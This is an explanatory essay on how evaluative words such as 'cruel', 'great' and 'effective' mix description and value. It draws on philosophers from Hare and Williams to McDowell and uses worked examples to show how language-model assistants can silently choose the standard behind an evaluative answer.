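# How Language Models Should Handle Words That Mix Fact and Value

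## Thin, thick and standard-relative words

People use evaluative language to judge things as good or bad, and much of it also describes those things. Calling a remark cruel condemns it and gives some idea of what it was like. Philosophers have argued since the mid-twentieth century about how the judgement and the description are related. The question now matters in practice because people ask evaluative questions of AI assistants, which run on language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text). A user might ask whether a certain ruler was great, whether a remark was cruel, or whether a job-training programme was effective.

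The facts alone do not answer any of these questions. Suppose the ruler gave the country its first written laws and also fought wars that killed a tenth of its people. Two historians can agree on every detail and still disagree about whether the ruler was "great", because one gives more weight to the laws and the other to the deaths. Suppose the remark was a joke about a colleague's stammer, and the colleague went home in tears although the speaker meant no harm. People who think cruelty requires an intention to hurt will say the remark was not cruel, but those who think carelessness is enough may well say it was. Suppose the training programme raised its participants' employment by four percentage points but left their pay unchanged. It was effective if the goal was jobs and four points is enough to count, but not if the goal was higher pay. Each answer depends on a *standard*, meaning the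 goals, measures, weights and cut-off someone uses to apply an evaluative word.

### Describing and evaluating

Roughly, a word's descriptive content is what it conveys about how a thing is, leaving open whether that is good or bad. Its evaluative content is what it conveys about whether the thing is good or bad, or whether to seek or avoid it. "Square", "gold" and "unequal in income" are descriptive, while "good", "wrong" and "ought" are evaluative. It is hard to turn this rough idea into a definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, there may be no neutral way to do much better than to make a long list of words that people generally count as descriptive and count the rest as evaluative.

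The obvious definitions of "descriptive" and "evaluative" each rely on a disputed view. On one definition, descriptive words express beliefs, which can be true or false, and evaluative words express attitudes such as approval, which cannot. Non-cognitivists hold this view, but cognitivists hold that a person who calls a remark cruel is stating a belief, just as a person who calls a table square is. Another definition equates the descriptive with the factual. This assumes that a value judgement cannot also state a fact, and words like "cruel" are among the main reasons some philosophers doubt that.

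The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* describes two ways to distinguish evaluative from descriptive words. The strong distinction holds that evaluations cannot be factual, while the weak one only defines descriptive words as those that are not evaluative. The weak distinction is not very informative, and some words are hard to place under it ("honest" is a standard example). But it is enough for deciding how an assistant should answer, because an answer can rest on an unstated standard whether or not there are facts about value.

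Simon Kirchin warns in *Thick Evaluation* (2017) that "descriptive" has two senses. In the first, a word is descriptive if speakers can use it to pick out some part of the world, and "unjust" or "elegant" may do that as well as "square" does. In the second, descriptive content conveys no value judgement. Only the second sense contrasts with "evaluative". Kirchin also argues that a large grey area lies between the evaluative and the descriptive, which includes "macabre" and "grotesque" and, more radically, "similar" and "relevant".

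### Thin and thick terms

A *thin term*, such as "good", "bad" or "wrong", evaluates something but conveys little about what it is like. A *thick term*, such as "cruel", "courageous" or "rude", both evaluates and describes. Kirchin introduces the distinction with the example of Maddy. Calling her bad expresses disapproval but conveys little about what she does, while calling her wicked conveys rather more. Saying that it is wrong, in the sense of unwise, to walk along a cliff edge gives a reason to keep away. Calling the edge dangerous also gives a reason, and it suggests something about the edge, for instance that it is high and crumbling.

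The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare drew the distinction in *The Language of Morals* (1952), before it had its present name. He divided evaluative words into primarily evaluative ones, which he later identified with thin terms, and secondarily evaluative ones, which he identified with thick terms. Hare thought that both kinds have a descriptive and an evaluative meaning. In 1963 he wrote that they differ in which meaning is more firmly attached to the word, and so less likely to change if speakers begin to use the word differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the test with Ebenezer Scrooge. If Scrooge used "generous" as a reproach, his listeners would still understand him, but if he used it to describe selfish acts, they would think he had misunderstood the word. The description is therefore the firmer part of "generous", which makes the term thick. The evaluation is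 the firmer part of "right", a thin term. People can apply "right" to acts that their listeners find appalling and still be understood, but a speaker who used it to condemn would cause confusion. Hare noted exceptions, such as "good effluent", which is a technical description in manuals of sewage disposal.

The labels come from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Williams held that concepts such as "coward", "lie", "brutality" and "gratitude" are guided by the world, in that a person can apply them rightly or wrongly, and people who have learned them can agree on whether they fit a new case. They also guide action, because when one applies, somebody often has a reason to do something, though other considerations may outweigh it. On Williams's view, very general concepts such as "right" guide action but are not guided by the world in this way.

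That last claim is the weak point of his account as a definition. A moral realist, who believes that there are facts about right and wrong, will say that "right" is guided by the world too. Hare's test avoids this problem because it can be restated as a test of whether speakers use a word to describe, evaluate or both, which leaves open what kind of meaning lies behind that use. Even the formula that thick terms "evaluate and also describe" is not quite neutral between theories. Hare took a thick term to be a description with a prescription attached, Williams denied that the two can be separated, and Kirchin regards thick concepts as wholly evaluative, only more specific than thin ones.

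Samuel Scheffler objected in 1987 that "just", "fair", "impartial", "autonomy" and "consent" are hard to classify as either thin or thick, and Williams later agreed that an important class of concepts lies in between. Anyone trying to write a complete list of thick words for an assistant to handle with special care would soon run into this problem.

### Where "great", "effective" and "successful" belong

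Of the three words in the opening questions, only "cruel" is a clear case of a thick term. "Great" is close to thin. Calling a ruler great tells the listener that the speaker ranks the ruler high, but not whether the ruler conquered provinces, reformed the courts or kept the peace. (Some speakers mean only that the ruler mattered a good deal.) Any further guidance comes from the noun. Williams observed that each kind of thing people evaluate comes with some standards for what makes a good one, though the standards may be local, vague or indeterminate. He also noted that "I simply don't like staying at good hotels" makes perfect sense, so a hotel's merits are distinct from a guest's preferences. Likewise, an assistant with no favourite rulers still needs a view of what makes a ruler good before it can call any of them great.

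"Effective" and "successful" are *standard-relative terms*, which apply only relative to a goal, measure or comparison. They need not express approval. A detective can call a poison effective or a burglary successful without admiring it. The most similar terms in the philosophical literature are phrases such as "a good knife" and "good with children". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these respect-relative, because they ascribe goodness in a respect that can be specified without evaluating anything. Philosophers disagree about whether "cruel" and "courageous" work in the same way.

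For this reason the classic arguments about thick concepts apply only partly to "effective". Those arguments concern whether a person could learn where a word like "chaste" applies without entering, at least in imagination, into the outlook that gives the word its point. A person can tell which burglaries succeeded without entering into the burglars' outlook. The value judgement lies mainly in choosing the goal, the measure and the comparison. Once these are settled, whether something was effective is largely a matter of evidence. The exception is a goal that itself contains a thick term. A school that wants to know whether its programme was effective in making pupils less cruel to one another faces all the difficulties of applying the word "cruel".

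### Artists, tall people and champions

Several other kinds of word resemble thick terms, and an assistant that confused them would look for the wrong remedy.

A person who makes sculptures for a living is an "artist" in one sense, but in another sense only a person who lives up to certain ideals is an artist, and a hack who turns out garden ornaments may not qualify. Psychologists and philosophers call concepts like this *dual character concepts* because they seem to have two criteria, one descriptive and one normative, and a case can meet either without the other. "Cruel" does not obviously have two separate criteria of this kind.

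The main evidence comes from a 2013 study by Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman, described in detail in *Are there really any dual-character concepts?* (Phillips and Plunkett, 2023). Participants read about George, who runs experiments for a company but does not care about finding the correct answers. They rated two statements on a seven-point scale: that there is a sense in which George is a scientist, and that ultimately he is not truly one. For concepts like "scientist", average agreement was just above the midpoint for both statements. For comparison, participants read about Laura, who fills prescriptions but has no interest in medicine or in helping people get well. For ordinary concepts like "pharmacist", they agreed that the person belonged to the category and rejected the claim that she did not.

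Phillips and Plunkett doubt that this reveals a special class of concepts. In three new studies, they found that supposedly ordinary terms can also produce the double verdict, that supposedly dual terms often don't, and that changing the surrounding conversation can change the verdict even with the original descriptions. They suspect the pattern reflects how flexibly people use words in general. Jessica Keiser, in *Dual Character Concept Terms*, thinks the words are polysemous, meaning they have several related meanings, and notes that French and Spanish mark the difference in their grammar or wording. The dispute matters less for an assistant than for a theory of concepts, because on any of these views "Is she an artist?" can have two correct answers, and a good reply may need to give both.

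*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses "harmful" as an example of an ambiguous word, since it can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, and "tall" as an example of a vague one. "Tall" has a single meaning, but no particular height makes a person tall. Readers have to choose a meaning for an ambiguous word and decide whether a given case fits the meaning of a vague one. A word can be both. Someone who takes "harmful" to mean emotional harm still has to decide how much distress is enough. "Cruel" is vague, but that isn't what makes it thick, since "tall" is vague without being thick, and calling someone cruel would still condemn them even if the word had a precise cut-off.

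The last related idea is the *essentially contested concept*. W. B. Gallie introduced the term in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) for concepts, such as art and democracy, whose proper use inevitably involves endless disputes about what that use is. He illustrated it with an imaginary championship in a game similar to skittles. The title goes to the team that plays the game best, not the one with the most points, and there are no official judges. One team relies on speed, others on direction, swerve or spin, and each team's supporters call their own side the champions.

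Gallie listed five conditions. The concept must credit someone with a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts, people must be able to rank those parts differently by importance, and the achievement must be open to changes that nobody can predict. Each party must also recognise that others contest its use of the concept, and must have some appreciation of the criteria the others rely on.

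Gallie argued that the supporters are disagreeing about the same thing if every team's style derives from a common exemplar, an earlier team or tradition whose play they all accept as the way to play the game. This was his reply to the objection that they are merely confused, and are using one word for fast bowling, straight bowling and so on. Matthew Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, finds the same structure in medical professionalism. Two camps both claim the physician William Osler as their ancestor but weight the components of professionalism differently, and neither is empirically wrong.

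"Cruel" does not meet Gallie's first condition, because cruelty is not a valued achievement. "Great", said of a ruler, comes much closer. This difference affects how much an assistant can help by listing a word's meanings. Doing so will often clear up a question about what is harmful, but it will not end an argument about whether a country is a democracy, because, as Gallie noticed, people who learn that others use the word differently still maintain that their own use is the proper one.

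### The silent choice of standard

Suppose the user asks whether the training programme was effective and the assistant says it was. The assistant has taken jobs rather than pay as the goal and treated four percentage points as enough, and the user has no way of knowing that. This is a *silent choice of standard*, in which the assistant relies on one of several reasonable standards without saying so. The answer may be true by the assistant's standard, but a user who cares about pay will take it to mean that the programme was effective at raising pay.

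Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a very similar problem, which they call ambiguity collapse. It occurs when a model picks one of several legitimate interpretations of a term, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally work out what the term should mean. One risk they list is normative smuggling, in which the model's criteria replace the user's while the result looks neutral. A parent who asks whether a film is "appropriate", or an employer who asks which applicant is most "qualified", may receive a value judgement presented as information. The silent choice of standard is a narrower notion because it concerns only what an answer leaves out, not the effect on public discussion.

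People make silent choices too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that language models are different because one system answers a very wide range of questions at scale, users often treat its output as final, and there is usually no identifiable author or procedure to appeal to. They suggest only that people are "perhaps" more likely to treat human answers as material for their own thinking. That comparison would need measuring, but the point about scale is harder to dispute.

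A model is not always at fault when it chooses an interpretation without saying so. Gur-Arieh and colleagues set aside cases in which a term has several interpretations but only one is clearly correct, and they accept that models must often pick an interpretation to be useful. If a user asks whether last night's backup was successful, the only sensible standard is that the files are all there and can be restored. Asking which standard the user meant would be annoying. The assistant also makes no silent choice when every reasonable standard leads to the same verdict, because its answer does not depend on which one it applied. A man who taunts a grieving child because he enjoys seeing the child cry is cruel whether or not cruelty requires an intention to hurt. The joke about the stammer is different because the verdict depends on the standard, and nothing in the user's question shows which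 standard the user holds.

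## What fixes the standard for "effective", "successful" and "great"

Anyone who calls a job-training programme effective relies on several choices. The speaker needs a goal, such as getting people into work, and a measure of progress towards it, such as the share of participants who have a job a year later. If there is more than one measure, the speaker must also decide how much each counts. The speaker then has to compare the result with something. A rise of four percentage points in employment is measured against what would have happened without the programme, and it may be large or small compared with the results of similar programmes. Finally, the speaker needs a cut-off, which is the smallest result they will count as effective. Two people who share a goal can still disagree about whether the programme is effective if they differ on any of the other choices.

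Speakers rarely state these choices. Listeners infer them from the noun, what they know of the speaker's aims, and what is normal for things of that kind. Sometimes they can't, because the conversation doesn't give them enough information.

### What the noun supplies

In *Good and Evil* (1956), the philosopher Peter Geach distinguished predicative adjectives, such as "red", from attributive ones, such as "good". A red car is something that is red and is a car, so if one person sees that a distant object is red and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, together they can conclude that it is a red car. Nobody could find out that something is a good car by combining separate reports that it is good and that it is a car. "Big" is also attributive, since a big flea is an animal but not a big animal.

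Geach held that "good" has the same meaning for knives and stomachs, even though different qualities make each good. He compared it to "square of", which has one meaning even though there is no single number you can multiply every number by to get its square. Any given number still has a definite square. Similarly, he argued, once the meaning of the noun is given, what "good" describes does not depend on people's tastes. Someone who cares nothing for cricket but understands the game can explain what makes a good batting wicket.

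"Effective" works similarly. The same tablet can be an effective sedative and an ineffective painkiller, so it makes no sense to ask whether it is effective without asking as what. Nouns such as "sedative" and "painkiller" supply the standard because they classify things by what they are for. Geach thought "event", by contrast, was too empty to supply any standard of goodness. Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god, but Geach considered it senseless to ask whether it was a good or bad event. "Programme", "policy" and "ruler" fall in between. A listener who hears that a policy was effective can infer that somebody wanted to achieve something, but not what.

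Critics reply that people sometimes evaluate things without relying on the noun. Someone can think a nuclear missile is evil and still accept that it is an excellent missile. A defender of Geach could say that the speaker has some other noun in mind, perhaps "thing to have in the world", but that phrase is about as empty as "event". Similarly, someone who asks whether a conqueror was great may be asking how well he ruled or whether the world was better because he lived.

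### Ends that nobody mentions

When the noun does not determine the goal, the conversation may. Stephen Finlay developed this idea into a general theory of evaluative language in *Confusion of Tongues* (2014). According to Gregory's (2015) review of the book, Finlay's end-relational account holds that to call something good is roughly to say that it increases the probability of some outcome. Finlay calls such an outcome an "end", even if nobody wants it. When a speaker does not mention the end, listeners most naturally assume that it is something the speaker wants.

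Gregory illustrates the theory with a person kicking a photocopier. A bystander says, "To make it scan, you have to log in first." Strictly, the sentence only describes how the machine works, but the bystander is using it to recommend logging in. Finlay thinks all normative language works this way. On this view, the words describe what will produce what, and the recommendation comes from people's purpose in saying them.

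The view that the standard depends on an end is controversial for "good", but it fits "effective" well, since few people would deny that being effective means producing outcomes. It also helps explain why choosing a standard without stating it misleads users, who will tend to assume the answer is about their own ends. An assistant could try to guess the user's end, but a wrong guess would also do harm.

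The standard for "successful" more often comes from the goals of the people who acted. A burglary is successful if the burglars get what they came for, whatever anyone else wanted. When one person acts with one clear aim, that goal is a matter of fact. The standard is less clear when a government funds a training programme to reduce unemployment but the charity that runs it is trying to raise pay.

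Finlay's theory works less well for things that people value for their own sake. Friendship may be good because it helps people live longer, but most people also think it is good apart from any such result. Finlay takes "good for its own sake" literally, to mean good for the purpose of promoting itself. He accepts that this makes everything good for its own sake. Because such statements are trivially true, he says, people have a reason to make them only for special purposes, in particular to press others to change their goals. Gregory's main worry is that this explains what people say better than what they think. A person who thinks hard and changes her mind about how to live has not pressed anyone to do anything, yet one would expect her to behave differently afterwards.

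### Scales and cut-offs

Suppose the goal is employment and we measure programmes by the change in the share of people with jobs. Each programme then has a place on a scale, and "effective" can work like "tall". Linguists call such words *gradable adjectives*, because things can have more or less of the property. *Multidimensional Adjectives* (D'Ambrosio and Hedden, 2023) summarises a theory from Christopher Kennedy and others. On this theory, "tall" assigns each person a height, and a person is tall if that height is at or above a threshold that depends on the context. In symbols, x is F if F(x) ≥ d, where F(x) is the degree to which x has the property and d is the threshold.

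The threshold for calling something effective often depends on a *comparison class*, the group of things the speaker is comparing it with. Someone who is tall for a jockey may be short for a basketball player. If most job-training programmes raise employment by one or two percentage points, one that raises it by four is effective by that standard. A minister who had expected ten points may still call it ineffective. Saying that one programme is more effective than another requires no threshold, just as one can say which of two people is taller without deciding whether either is tall.

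Some gradable adjectives do not need a comparison class because their scale has an end point. A glass is full when it can hold no more, and a wire is bent if it has any bend in it. "Successful" is like "full" when it describes a backup, which is successful only if every file is there. People seem to use "effective" sometimes like "bent", to mean that a thing has some effect, and sometimes like "tall", to mean that the effect is large for things of that kind. A drug that reliably shortens a week-long cold by an hour is effective in the first sense but not the second, so a researcher and a patient could easily misunderstand each other if one of them called it effective.

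### When there are several measures

A single scale is often not enough to judge a programme, because it may raise employment but lower pay. D'Ambrosio and Hedden call an adjective *multidimensional* if its application depends on several underlying dimensions. Their main example is "healthy". Suzy may have better joints than Bill but a worse heart, and whether she is healthier overall depends somehow on both.

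One way to avoid the problem is to treat such words as ambiguous. Kennedy suggested this for "large" as applied to cities, which can refer to either population or sprawl. D'Ambrosio and Hedden reply that people can also use "large" in a way that depends on both. The two views are compatible to some extent, since one adjective may have readings of each kind. Sassoon (2017) discusses this possibility in *Tests of scale structure theory in dimensional and multidimensional adjectives*.

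Galit Sassoon proposed that different adjectives combine their dimensions by different rules. A person is healthy only if she reaches the threshold on every dimension of health, but she is sick if she is ill in any one respect. She is intelligent if she reaches the threshold on enough dimensions, and the context determines how many are enough. "Successful" can follow any of these rules. Suppose a programme aims to improve jobs, pay and health, and reaches its targets only for jobs and health. A funder who requires all three targets will say it failed. A press officer who requires only one will say it succeeded, and so will an auditor who requires two.

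D'Ambrosio and Hedden think these rules give poor results for comparisons. If one person is healthier than another only when she does at least as well in every respect, then in most pairs of people, including Suzy and Bill, neither is healthier. Counting the dimensions on which people reach the threshold treats two people with the same count as equally intelligent, even if one scores higher than the other on every dimension.

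### When no rule for combining will do

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's preferences into one social ranking can meet a short list of plausible conditions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden apply the theorem to adjectives by putting dimensions in the place of voters. Suppose there are finitely many dimensions and a finite number of things to rank, at least three. Then no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

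- The rule uses only the order of the things on each dimension. It ignores the size of the gaps between them and makes no comparisons between one dimension and another.
- It produces a complete and consistent overall ranking, in which ties are allowed.
- It works for every logically possible combination of values on the dimensions.
- If one thing is above another on every dimension, it is above it overall.
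- The overall ranking of two things depends only on how those two stand on each dimension, and not on any third thing.
- No single dimension always decides the overall ranking whenever it places one thing above another.

A majority vote among the dimensions of success can fail to identify a best option. Suppose an official ranks three school programmes, P, Q and R, by attendance, test scores and parents' approval. The order is P, Q, R for attendance, Q, R, P for scores and R, P, Q for approval. P beats Q on attendance and approval, Q beats R on attendance and scores, and R beats P on scores and approval. Each programme therefore loses to one of its rivals, and none is best. This is Condorcet's paradox. Arrow's theorem is more general, because it shows that no method of combining the rankings can meet all of the theorem's conditions.

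If all the conditions governed "healthy", people could say that Suzy was healthier than Bill in some respect but never that she was healthier overall. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find this implausible, because people make overall comparisons all the time. They think the best responses are to drop the requirement that the ranking be complete and consistent, or to let the rule use more information than the order on each dimension.

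The second way out requires better measurement. Gaps on a temperature scale can be compared, since a rise that is twice as large as another in Celsius is also twice as large in Fahrenheit. If every dimension is like this, and gaps on different dimensions can also be compared, then the rule can multiply each value by a weight and add up the results. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that some rules of this kind satisfy all of Arrow's other conditions. But infinitely many sets of weights satisfy them, so comparable measurements make an overall ranking possible without determining which ranking is right.

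Real evaluations often mix different kinds of scale. The gaps between test scores may be meaningful, costs also have a meaningful zero, and parents may only have ranked the programmes. Hedden and Nebel (2024) report in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* that Anna Khmelnitskaya proved that, in such cases, seemingly plausible conditions on combining the dimensions cannot all hold. They argue that the result depends on too restrictive a view of measurement, and that a more flexible view allows many ways of combining the dimensions. That would remove the impossibility but leave an evaluator with more rules to choose from.

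### Two tutoring programmes

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice. A school is comparing two tutoring programmes, and nobody disputes the results.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the average score | 8 points | 5 points |
| Rise in the weakest pupils' scores | 2 points | 7 points |
| Cost per pupil | $1,000 | $500 |

The results do not show which programme is more effective, even though both gains are in the same unit and Arrow's theorem does not apply to a choice between only two programmes. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight on the average gain, and 1 − w the weight on the weakest pupils' gain. Leaving cost aside, programme A scores 8w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 6w, and programme B scores 5w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 2w. A scores higher only if w is greater than 0.625. A head teacher who weights the two gains equally will choose B, and one who gives the average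 gain three quarters of the weight will choose A.

The weakest pupils already count towards the average, like everyone else, so giving their gain a separate weight, w, gives them extra priority. How much priority they should have is a question about fairness, so further testing of pupils won't reveal the right value of w.

Adding weighted gains is also a choice. D'Ambrosio and Hedden discuss a rule that multiplies values instead, after raising each to the power of its weight. This rule suits measures that have a true zero but no common unit, and it doesn't allow negative values. With the same numbers, A scores 8^w × 2^(1 − w) and B scores 5^w × 7^(1 − w), so A wins only if w exceeds about 0.727. Multiplying favours B more than adding does because a very low value on either measure, such as A's 2, lowers the score more. At a weight of 0.7, the school would choose A if it added and B if it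 multiplied.

Cost changes the verdict again. A costs $1,000 a pupil and raises the average by 8 points. B costs $500 and raises it by 5, or 10 points per $1,000. B also gives the weakest pupils more per dollar, so it is better on this measure whatever the weights. But gain per dollar is not always the right measure. B's lower price matters a great deal if the school has $50,000 and a long waiting list, because it can put 50 pupils through A or 100 through B. If it has $1,000 for each pupil and no other use for the money, the price makes no difference.

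Some comparisons don't depend on the choice of weights. Suppose programme C costs $600 a pupil and raises the average by 4 points and the weakest pupils' scores by 1. C is worse than B in every respect, so B is more effective on any sensible weighting. D'Ambrosio and Hedden call a sentence determinately true if it is true under every combining rule that the context leaves open. "B is more effective than C" meets this test, but "A is more effective than B" meets it only if something in the conversation narrows the choice of weights. So comparisons can be vague even though they need no cut-off.

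### Once the goal is named

People may still have to make value judgements after somebody has named the goal, although Geach's remarks about knives and wickets suggest that only factual questions remain. Finlay's theory also suggests this, since it treats "good" relative to an end as a claim about probability.

"Effective at lowering blood pressure" is an almost entirely factual description. Doctors agree on the unit of measurement, and a trial can compare patients who take the drug with patients who take a placebo. Someone still has to decide how long to wait before measuring and how large a fall is enough. But a speaker can avoid setting a cut-off by giving the size of the average fall, and the word "effective" would then add nothing. The drug's side effects may make it a bad choice for a given patient, but they don't make it less effective at lowering blood pressure.

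For "effective at improving lives" the claim is false. Suppose a programme raises its participants' incomes by a tenth and adds an hour to their daily journey to work. Whether their lives have improved depends on what makes a life better, and more data on incomes and journeys will not settle that. An evaluator could ask participants how satisfied they are, but using satisfaction as the measure already assumes a view of what a good life is. "The programme improves lives" is therefore a mixed claim, an empirical claim in which a value judgement defines at least one variable. Geach admitted a similar difficulty in getting from "human act" to a descriptive sense of "good human act", which he found much harder than with things like knives, though he thought it could be done.

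Naming the goal removes the value judgement from "effective" only when the goal is descriptive and either there is one measure or all reasonable ways of combining the measures agree. The tutoring programmes show why a descriptive goal may not be enough. The goal of raising test scores contains no evaluative word, but calling a programme effective at it leaves open whose scores matter most. The same problem could arise with a blood-pressure drug that helped most patients a little and a few patients a great deal.

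### Disputes over "great"

Two teachers may disagree about which tutoring programme is more effective because one is thinking of average results and the other of the weakest pupils. Once they realise this, they can agree that programme A is more effective at raising the average and programme B at helping the weakest. They may still disagree about which to buy, but they can discuss that without using the word "effective".

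"Great" is harder to deal with in this way. Two historians who weigh a ruler's laws and wars differently will agree that the ruler was a great lawgiver and a disastrous general. But they will still disagree about whether this was a great ruler, much as the rival supporters in W. B. Gallie's example kept arguing over which team were the champions.

This persistence is a problem for any theory on which the standard is part of what a speaker says. In *Disagreement Lost and Found*, Finlay discusses views on which people can mean different things by the same moral sentence. In his example, Immanuel and Jeremy might both say that one ought to tell the truth even to a maniac with an axe. Immanuel would mean that telling the truth is necessary for acting on a principle that everyone could follow, and Jeremy that it is necessary for maximising happiness. If Jeremy denied the sentence instead, he would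 not be contradicting Immanuel. By the same reasoning, the two historians would not be disagreeing, because one could be right about greatness in lawmaking and the other about greatness in keeping people alive.

Philosophers have often concluded that people who really disagree must mean the same thing by their words. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) retells the classic case, R. M. Hare's story of a missionary among cannibals. The missionary and the cannibals both use "good" as a general term of praise, but they apply it to different sorts of people and actions. They seem to disagree about who is good, which looks like evidence that they share a concept of goodness.

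Plunkett and Sundell argue in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* that genuine disagreement doesn't show that people mean the same thing by a word without a substantial further argument, because they can also disagree about how to use the word. In *Metalinguistic Negotiation* they describe speakers who negotiate which concepts to use, how to make a vague term more precise or how to set a standard that depends on context, without asserting conflicting things. On this account, each historian is proposing a standard for "great" and rejecting the other's.

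People who draw the line for "tall" at different heights seldom quarrel about it. But calling a ruler great usually expresses admiration, and it can affect who gets a statue and whose example politicians follow. A historian who accepts the other side's standard for "great" gives up some influence over whom people admire and imitate, so the historians have a reason to argue about the word even when each understands perfectly well what the other means.

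In *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, Marques objects that metalinguistic negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. For example, two librarians might negotiate whether a long short story counts as a novel when only its shelving is at stake, and two citizens might disagree about whether to put up a statue without discussing the meaning of "great". Marques concludes that a full account of how people talk about value needs stronger commitments about the nature of norms.

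Another explanation, which Finlay compares with the metalinguistic one, is that the parties have conflicting attitudes. One historian wants people to admire the ruler and the other does not, and they cannot both get what they want. A moral realist would offer a simpler explanation, that there is a fact about how much laws and deaths matter and at least one historian is wrong about it. On all these theories, the historians can still be in conflict when they fully understand each other.

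A conditional answer is less useful for "great" than for "effective". An assistant can say that a ruler ranks high if lasting institutions matter most and low if lives lost matter most. That explains what historians disagree about, but a user who wants to know whether the ruler deserves a statue still has to decide how to weigh the institutions against the deaths.

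## The argument that fact and value cannot be separated

An assistant can often answer a question about whether a programme was effective by naming a goal and reporting the evidence. It may not be able to answer questions about cruelty this way. In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell argued that there may be no factual description that fits all cruel acts and no others, and that the same may be true of any other evaluative word. Without such a description, an assistant cannot give a purely factual answer to whether a joke about a colleague's stammer was cruel and leave the user to decide separately whether to condemn it. It could report that the joke caused distress the speaker could have foreseen, but this would not settle whether the joke was cruel.

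### McDowell's argument

R. M. Hare and the American philosopher Charles Stevenson thought that thick terms do have factual descriptions of this kind. According to *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument*, they held roughly that to apply a thick term to something is to say that it has certain purely descriptive qualities and to approve or disapprove of it for having them.

McDowell criticised Hare and J. L. Mackie in *Non-cognitivism and Rule-Following*. *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts, 2011) explains that McDowell took both to believe that the world contains no values and that people project values onto it. On that view, someone who correctly calls an act cruel detects a value-free feature of the act and reacts to it with an attitude. McDowell called separating the feature from the attitude "disentangling". He doubted that this was always possible, because he doubted that there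 was always a value-free feature to detect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his argument in three steps. The *extension* of a concept is the set of things it correctly applies to, and "factual" here means free of value judgements.

1. If a concept consists of a factual description with the same extension plus an evaluation, then a person could master its extension without understanding its evaluative point.
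2. Nobody could master its extension without understanding its evaluative point.
3. Therefore the concept does not consist of such a description plus an evaluation.

The reasoning behind step 1 is that if some description fits all cruel acts and no others, anyone who can tell what fits the description can pick out the cruel acts, even if they see nothing wrong with them. Step 2, the *outsider premise*, rests on a thought experiment.

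McDowell asks readers to imagine a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who does not share its outlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests the word "lewd" as an example. The outsider might be an anthropologist who cannot engage, even in imagination, with the sexual morality that gives the word its point. She can record which acts the locals call lewd, what people were wearing and who was watching, but she cannot ask herself whether a new act would shock someone who thought as they do. Kirchin notes that real anthropologists draw on their own evaluative concepts to understand other people's, and to that extent they stop being outsiders. Disagreeing with a community does not make someone an outsider either, since an atheist may know what believers will find blasphemous.

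To master a word's extension, the outsider must do more than remember past verdicts. She must apply the word correctly to new cases and recognise her own mistakes. Kirchin gives the example of a small child who desperately wants some chocolate. Refusing her might be cruel, but kind if the aim is to protect her teeth. If somebody has just hurt her feelings, it may be kinder to share the chocolate after all. An outsider who follows the rule that it is kind to refuse chocolate to protect a child's teeth will get this last case wrong. She can add an exception, but some further fact could make the new rule fail too. Kirchin calls this *outrunning*, because the concept seems to outrun any factual list of the cases so far.

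The outsider might want to predict how the insiders will use the word, or to learn where it correctly applies. These can differ because insiders make mistakes. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* avoids the problem by considering only cases in which the insiders are right.

### Descriptive equivalence and shapelessness

If McDowell's argument succeeds, it refutes *descriptive equivalence*. This is the claim that, for every thick term, someone has or could acquire a purely factual description that applies to exactly the same things and that people can understand without already understanding the term. The last condition rules out descriptions such as "causes suffering in a cruel way". If descriptive equivalence is true, evaluation makes no difference to which acts are cruel.

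Many philosophers go further and take the argument to support *inseparability*, the view that a thick concept does not divide into distinct factual and evaluative parts. *Separability* is the view that it does. But "cruel" could have two distinct parts even if the factual part alone did not determine what the word applies to, because the evaluative part might help to determine it. Roberts and the Stanford Encyclopedia both point out that McDowell's argument does not rule out analyses of this kind, so on their reading it defeats Hare's version of separability but not every version.

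McDowell's discussion also contains a more radical idea, which philosophers now call *shapelessness*. This is the claim that the things an evaluative term covers have no real similarity that anyone could grasp in non-evaluative terms, whether or not such a similarity is part of the term's meaning. Margaret Little, whom Väyrynen quotes, said that a person can be cruel by kicking a dog, by making fun of someone sensitive, or by forgetting to ask a friend to a party. Causing pain is not what makes these acts cruel, since a doctor who performs a spinal tap causes pain and is not cruel. Little thought no one could say what cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty.

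Most philosophers accept that two acts cannot differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some other way, a principle called *supervenience*. If the stammer joke was cruel and a very similar joke was not, something else must have been different, such as who was listening. A natural objection is that some factual pattern must therefore run through all cruel acts. McDowell replied that supervenience guarantees a factual difference between a cruel act and one that is not cruel, but not that all cruel acts have the same thing in common.

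Shapelessness would explain why the outsider fails, because she would be looking for a factual pattern that isn't there. A new word for the pattern would not help, because people could learn where to apply it only if they already understood "cruel". Roberts stresses that this explanation is not specific to thick terms. McDowell did not distinguish thick terms from thin ones in the paper, and if evaluative words are shapeless, so is "good".

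### How one concept could both describe and evaluate

Inseparabilists have to explain how a concept can be both factual and evaluative without having separate factual and evaluative parts. It cannot be wholly evaluative and also wholly free of evaluation, because that is a contradiction. They also cannot say that it is partly factual and partly evaluative, since that is their opponents' view.

Bernard Williams wrote that thick concepts "seem to express a union of fact and value". He imagined a "hypertraditional society", whose members rarely reflect on their way of life and have only thick concepts. They can know that an act is dishonourable, but they have no concept of "bad" that could be part of this judgement. Philosophers who think that thin concepts come first deny that such a society is possible, because they think nobody could understand "dishonourable" without some grasp of "bad".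 Williams's example therefore illustrates the claim that fact and value are inseparable more than it supports it.

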